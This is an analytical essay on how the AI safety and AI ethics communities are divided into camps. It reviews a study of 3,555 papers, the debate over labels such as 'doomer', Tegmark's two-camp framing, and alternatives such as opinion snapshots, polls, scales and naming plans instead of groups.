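*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines the content of 3,555 papers: 1,775 ethics papers from the field's two main conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection, 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

The vocabularies differ much as you would expect. Only the ethics papers discussed racial disparity, injustice, facial recognition and the lack of any way to appeal an automated decision, while only the safety papers discussed catastrophic risk, backdoor attacks, errors on unfamiliar data and the world after AGI.

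But the fields also study many of the same problems, including opaque models, misleading benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use, though they often ask different questions about them. When a model is opaque, ethics researchers ask whether a rejected applicant can get an explanation and act on it, while safety researchers try to understand the model's internal workings so they can monitor and control it. On open-weight models, ethics researchers write more about liability and safety researchers more about misuse.

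Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then had a language model score each available full text on two scales: how far it engaged with the other field's positions and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. High or low scores on the two scales give four forms of engagement:

| Form | Engages with the other field? | Combines their concerns? | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | No | No | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | No | Yes | 72 |
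| Critical bridging | Yes | Yes | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Yes | No | 32 |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mention the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but a low score doesn't show that anyone refused. Someone who writes about noisy data and never mentions racial justice may have no opinion about the ethics field, or may admire it.

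Open hostility is rare and comes mostly from the ethics side, which accounts for 26 of the 32 confrontational papers. This fits Häggström's impression that most calls for the other side to back off come from the ethics side. The argument is mainly about values. About a third of the confrontational papers dealt with learning human preferences, often to question whether anyone can combine conflicting values into one target for an AI. None dealt with making models robust against attack, a subject in about a fifth of the disengaged papers.

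Even the 163 papers outside the disengaged group seldom rejected a danger outright. A second language model recorded 1,254 stances on particular risks and remedies in these papers. It coded 71% as endorsements, 26% as qualified acceptance and only 1.4% as arguments that a risk was overblown or a remedy inadequate. These figures probably understate the conflict, because an ethics critic can endorse every risk on a list and still reject safety researchers' priorities.

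The scores are also rather uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh rated 272 papers themselves, and their ratings initially agreed only modestly with the model's, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own ratings, so the later figures aren't an independent check. They didn't compare the coding of stances with a separate human judgment.

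### Separate fields and opposed beliefs

The papers show that AI safety and ethics are partly separate fields, but not whether their members hold opposed beliefs. AI researchers, like others, specialize because of their training, their equipment and the conferences that will accept their work. Cardiologists and oncologists, for example, publish in different journals, use different words and seldom write papers together, but this doesn't mean that cardiologists doubt the danger of cancer. Finding out whether safety and ethics researchers disagree would require asking them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately leave worldviews out of their study for a similar reason.

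It is just as easy to assume wrongly that safety researchers agree with one another. Yudkowsky, Christiano and much of the staff of OpenAI and Anthropic would count as safety researchers in either study, yet they disagree about whether trial and error can work and whether anyone should be building these systems. Soares's exchange with Carlsmith showed that close contact doesn't necessarily settle such disputes.

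## Objections to sorting people into camps

A typology could make the debate about AI worse even if it fitted the survey data perfectly. Critics complain that the names of camps are insults, that people who devise typologies flatter their own side, that readers guess people's motives from their camp, and that labels encourage people to accept a whole set of beliefs at once.

### Names that opponents chose

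"Doomer" and "decel" (short for "decelerationist", an accelerationist's word for someone who wants AI slowed down) are mostly names people give their opponents. *Some reasons to not say "Doomer"* argues that the word turns a belief that evidence can change into an identity that people defend. The word is also vague, since the post's author had taken it to mean someone with a P(doom) above roughly 80%, but people at a party gave several other definitions. It also conflates a forecast with a policy position, because a person can expect doom without supporting any particular law.

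The best reply came from a reader who uses the word "doomer". The reader argued that people need a name for a movement that spends tens of millions of dollars a year on politics. "AI safety" now covers people with a different program, and Yudkowsky's replacement, "AI notkilleveryoneism", never caught on. The reader felt forced to choose between an inaccurate name and a rude one, and chose the rude one. The post had suggested "AI pessimist", but another reader pointed out that this also describes Gebru and Bender, who are harshly critical of the doomers.

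The reply is a reason to have a short name, but not an insulting one. The post's other suggestion was to use an exact description, such as "people who assign 80+% to doom". That is clumsy, but the author thinks the clumsiness may help by making it more tiresome to discuss people than arguments.

Skeptics' doubts about AI have also been explained as a psychological reaction. Mind Matters (2026) objects to an article that called such doubts "denialism" and described them as the first stage of grief over losing our "cognitive supremacy" to machines. It argues that someone who claimed AI systems never improve would be denying a fact, but that holding a different view isn't a psychological symptom.

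### Where the mapmaker stands

Hoffman, Schneier and Sanders, and the founders of STABL all drew up typologies in which their own position looks best. Aaronson placed himself in the Reform camp in the same post where he introduced it. *AI Doomer Doublethink*, a cruder example published by Internet of Bugs in 2026, divides the debate into accelerationists, doomers, cheerleaders and skeptics. Its author, a skeptic, calls the skeptics' argument "pretty straightforward", describes the doomers as a mixture of true believers and "grifters", and says the cheerleaders, who lend their good reputations to the doomers, are "by far the worst".

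The bias can also lie in the choice of examples. Schneier on Security says that many reformers know from experience how algorithms can harm people. It illustrates the doomsayers' philosophy with Sam Bankman-Fried, the disgraced cryptocurrency billionaire. Both descriptions may be accurate, but they favor the reformers by representing them with their most sympathetic members and the doomsayers with a convicted fraudster.

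Anyone who knows the debate well enough to classify its camps probably has opinions about it, but a partisan can still classify them accurately. It is fairer to judge a typology by whether people recognize themselves in it. Internet of Bugs does surprisingly well on this test for several paragraphs, setting out the argument for doom step by step in a form that Yudkowsky and Soares would mostly accept.

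*Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025) divides people in AI safety into Camp A, who want to "race to superintelligence safely", and Camp B, who don't want to race. Max Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence puts him in Camp B. One reader was annoyed that Tegmark didn't seem to understand a third position, which is to try hard for global coordination, invest in safety in case that fails, and not ask a relatively responsible developer to stop alone. Neither camp's description fits this position, which plenty of moderate alignment researchers could hold.

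### Guessing motives from membership

In 2026, the newsletter The Dossier attributed a shared motive to two kinds of "AI Doomers". It described the first as effective altruists in San Francisco who expect extinction, and the second as companies such as Anthropic that say they can manage the danger. It said both "fundamentally agree" that they should be in charge, despite their quarrels.

One serious argument is that if the law allows only a few approved companies to build advanced AI, and friendly outside experts decide who gets approval, start-ups and open-source developers may never be able to compete. The word "safety" can also cover both preventing clear harm and deciding which opinions a model may express. The Dossier argues that this happened at social media companies, where rules on misinformation grew into what it calls a censorship regime, and it predicts that AI will give gatekeepers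 much more power over what people write and think. It favors dealing with AI's risks through engineering, open debate and laws that reward good conduct instead.

None of this depends on anyone's motives. A licensing system could entrench the largest companies even if everyone who designed it meant well, which is partly why Narayanan and Kapoor also dislike such systems. The Dossier grants that most doomers are sincere. Its claim about what they want is much weaker, because wanting nobody to build superintelligence is different from wanting to build it yourself. The Dossier says the hard-liners would settle for having their friends in charge if a halt proved impossible, but it quotes nobody who says so, and Soares's proposed halt would stop Anthropic along with everyone else.

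Other people infer nearly the opposite from the same membership. When somebody shared *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* on the Effective Altruism Forum, they concluded "with dismay" that most of effective altruism was in Camp A, racing to superintelligence. Another user answered with a poll of 39 people on the forum:

| Preferred policy on AGI | Share |
|---|---|
| Never build it | 13% |
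| Pause now in some form | 26% |
| Pause if a particular event or threshold occurs | 21% |
| Other regulation | 31% |
| Neutral | 5% |
| Accelerate in a safe US laboratory | 5% |

The first user replied that the respondents didn't include the large donors or anyone representing the main organizations, which is a fair point about such a small poll. But this reply changes the claim from one about what effective altruists believe to one about what a few powerful ones do with their money.

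Financial interests provide the best case for considering motives. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Michel Justen notes that Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), was also a major early investor in Anthropic. Justen also discloses that Coefficient Giving funds his employer. Readers are right to want such facts and to check interested parties' claims more carefully, but a financial interest doesn't prove an argument wrong.

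Internet of Bugs argues that groups warning of extinction distract people from present harm, but says it doesn't know whether they intend to and "couldn't care less". This avoids the question of intent, and it is a better kind of claim because researchers can test an effect. The little evidence there is, from Grunewald and Friedrich, points against a distracting effect.

### The "false binary"

The fullest comparison of stereotypes with actual views is by Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*. They capitalize "Ethics" and "Alignment" to show that they mean the popular caricatures:

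| | Ethics | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Main worry | Social harms, such as bias and inequality | Human extinction |
| Source of the danger | Prejudice and inequality, which technology amplifies | The difficulty of specifying human goals |
| Kind of problem | Social | Technical |
| Excitement about recent AI | Unjustified | Justified |
| Developers' control over the outcome | High | Limited by competition and geopolitics |
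| Effective altruism and longtermism | Rejects them | Takes its motivation from them |

Even the usual names for the two sides are misleading. Using "safety" only for extinction risk implies that a wrongful arrest caused by a biased system isn't a safety problem. "Ethics" suggests that the other side isn't concerned with ethics, though longtermism is itself a view in moral philosophy. Harms labeled "near-term", such as discrimination, will continue for the foreseeable future.

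Bristow and colleagues accept that the disagreement is real. They think the deepest difference is over how likely AI is to escape human control, and that this drives later quarrels about urgency, funding and whether the other side is arguing in good faith. The camps also differ in values. They describe Alignment's agenda as mainly utilitarian, aiming to protect the greatest number of people, including future ones, while Ethics gives priority to those who already bear the heaviest burdens.

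The two sides nevertheless agree on a good deal. Both think technology companies usually don't take ethics and responsibility seriously, worry that faults built into AI now will be harder to remove later, and support many of the same rules. On other questions, such as whether open models are dangerous or whether intelligence can be measured, people's answers may depend only loosely on which side they are on.

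A stereotype of a camp can include only traits that most members have and still not describe most members. Suppose that each of the six traits in one column is true of 80% of that camp, and that the traits are independent of each other. Only 26% of members would then have all six (0.8⁶). The real traits surely go together to some extent, so the share would be higher, but a reader who assumes that a member has all six will often be wrong.

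The paper's main weakness is that it relies more on argument than on measurement. Its account of how the groups "actually" differ repeats some of the caricature, including the claim that Alignment looks for technical solutions to abstract problems, without measuring how many researchers fit that description. Bristow and colleagues also withhold some of their references, partly to protect individuals, so readers can't check who said some of the harsher things.

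Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh supply a little of the missing evidence. In 163 AI safety and AI ethics papers that engage with the other field or combine both fields' concerns, none of 15 themes was significantly more common in one field's papers. However, overlap was most likely in these papers, and the sample is small enough to miss moderate differences. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also warn about stereotypes, such as the idea that all safety researchers are committed longtermists or that ethics researchers deny what AI can do. But they kept the two-field division in their own study because it was practically useful.

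### Taking on the whole package

A label may also change what people believe. A reader of *Benefits/Risks of Scott Aaronson's Orthodox/Reform Framing* agreed with six statements on one side of Aaronson's list and two on the other. The reader accepted that opinions might form two broad clusters, but feared that describing one typical position in each would pull people towards it. Even people with no loyalty to a camp could adopt the described position because it comes to mind first. In a young field, that might stop people from exploring other views.

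Labels also make it easier to dismiss an argument because of who makes it. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes David Sacks as saying that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said the idea of imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong". Even if Krishnan had been right about the date, that would have answered only question 1. It wouldn't have shown that people could control a superintelligence that arrived later, but using one word for a whole set of beliefs makes one failed forecast look like a refutation of them all.

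People who reject some of their camp's beliefs can face public criticism. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, says a prominent effective altruist publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" for co-founding an AI start-up. He still considers himself an effective altruist in the ways that matter, but he disagrees with most of the community about slowing AI down.

The reply is that the beliefs in a package often belong together for good reason. The reader of Aaronson's scheme gave the example of people who expect AGI to come from scaling up present methods, who are reasonably more excited about alignment research on present models. Nobody has time to check every argument, so it is also reasonable to give more weight to people who have been right before. But a camp's name is a poor guide to who has been right. Christiano and Yudkowsky have both warned of AI takeover for years, but their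 forecasts should be judged separately.

Nobody knows how much harm labels do. No published experiment appears to have tested whether they change how people judge arguments about AI, although one would be easy to run. Researchers could show participants the same argument for a pause, attributed at random to "a doomer", to "a researcher who thinks AI could cause human extinction" or to nobody, and then ask them how convincing it was and what else the speaker probably believes. Bristow and colleagues cite political scientists who consider sorting people into opposed groups a risk factor for destructive conflict. That research makes the worry plausible, but it is about other subjects, and we can't tell from the stories of Barnett and Sacks whether the same people would have been kinder or more careful without the labels.

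### What a map can show

Typologies are most useful to people who start with an even simpler picture. One reader of the post on Aaronson's framing compared them to personality types. Many people assume that everyone thinks roughly as they do, so learning that there are four types, or sixteen, is a big improvement, but it becomes harmful if they stop there. Outsiders who read Aaronson will learn that AI safety has two camps instead of one, while insiders will notice that they partly agree with both and conclude that the picture is too simple.

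Justen wrote his guide as a talk for new AI journalists, who need to know the camps. A reporter who thinks of AI safety as one group can't explain why some of Anthropic's fiercest critics also fear human extinction. Justen shows that people around Yudkowsky tend to see the company as hypocritical, while many around Open Philanthropy see it as the cautious developer that might prevent a catastrophe. This split is also a good answer to The Dossier.

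He is also careful about what counts as a tribe. He leaves out "China hawks" because people use "beat China" to defend opposite policies. Safety advocates want to deny China advanced chips, while the tech right has argued for selling them so that the world depends on American technology. He warns that membership doesn't reveal a person's exact beliefs and asks his audience not to pick a tribe. The guide still has lapses, such as naming the wider coalition around the ethics critics "Bluesky AI", after a social network. Few of its members would probably choose that name.

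People who want to prevent superintelligence and people who are building it both say they work on AI safety. One of Tegmark's defenders thought the shared name let the builders benefit from an alliance that shouldn't exist. Tegmark says most people, including top decision-makers, don't know about the division between these groups and ask him whether he is "a boomer or a doomer". Several critics of his post agreed that the disagreement was important, but they objected to the question "which side are you in?" and wanted people to argue about a specific belief instead.

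Signatures on the 2025 statement, which Tegmark uses to tell the camps apart, are an unreliable test. Tegmark reports that someone at a leading company would have signed if not for the professional consequences. An OpenAI employee declined because "superintelligence" has no agreed definition and a prohibition might drive development into secrecy. Another reader liked the statement's condition on scientific consensus but not its condition on public support, citing Brexit. None of the three had said they wanted a race.

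### Alternatives to camps

*AI Views Snapshots* (2023) proposed asking individuals what they think, using a blank chart of questions to fill in and share. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, made the chart because he was tired of arguments on Twitter about who belonged to the "Rightthink Tribe". He hoped for more "concrete claims, details, and probabilities" and fewer slogans. He published his own answers separately so that others could fill in theirs before seeing his.

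A snapshot can show that a person agrees with the pessimists about the danger and with Andreessen about regulation, but it is hard to use for describing a large group, because twenty yes-or-no questions allow more than a million combinations of answers, and answers given as probabilities allow far more. It also leaves out who funds whom, which a journalist may need to know. Somebody still has to choose the questions, and Bensinger admits that he left out many important ones. Six months later he posted his own map of perspectives, which Bristow and colleagues reprint.

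*Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* put the same questions to 15 alignment researchers and to ordinary forum users, because people had very different impressions of what the community believed. The results for each question can correct those impressions, but readers can't tell which views go together unless the organizers also publish each person's full set of answers.

Continuous scales avoid sharp boundaries, so a small change of mind no longer moves someone into another camp. Bristow and colleagues reproduce a chart with many such scales. The data from Field and Pew may fit a scale at least as well as groups. But a position on a scale doesn't show the reasons for it, and positions in the middle are especially hard to interpret. Someone halfway between "AI is safe" and "AI is deadly" may expect moderate harm, may be torn between the two extremes, or may never have thought about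 it. Scales also don't cover the organizations that hire lobbyists.

Software can look for groups in what people write instead of starting with an author's categories. *AI discourse analyzed* had an AI summarize about 400,000 tweets from some 740 influential accounts and then cluster the summaries. It found five main groups, including "The Pragmatic Safety Establishment" and "The High P(doom)ers". This method makes it harder for an author to invent a camp for opponents. But it leaves out people who post little or have little influence, and the summaries may omit the mixed opinions that a typology should explain.

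The last alternative is to name a claim or a plan instead of a group. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* responds to Tegmark this way. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination and build superintelligence safely later, and Plan 2 is to make the transition go well even if the race continues. Someone can support both plans, which is harder with Tegmark's two sides. The post argues that even someone who thinks Plan 2 is more likely to work may have reason to give their next dollar to Plan 1, because it receives much less money.

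This is probably the best replacement in an argument about what to do, though it understates the conflict. One commenter pointed out that somebody who expects alignment to succeed and isn't trying to stop the race has a reason to go faster, which directly harms Plan 1. Another complained that most of the relevant power belongs to people who don't sincerely hold either position. The post itself soon goes back to sorting people when it introduces "Type 3" people, who want status and have persuaded themselves that they must build superintelligence first because they would do it most safely.
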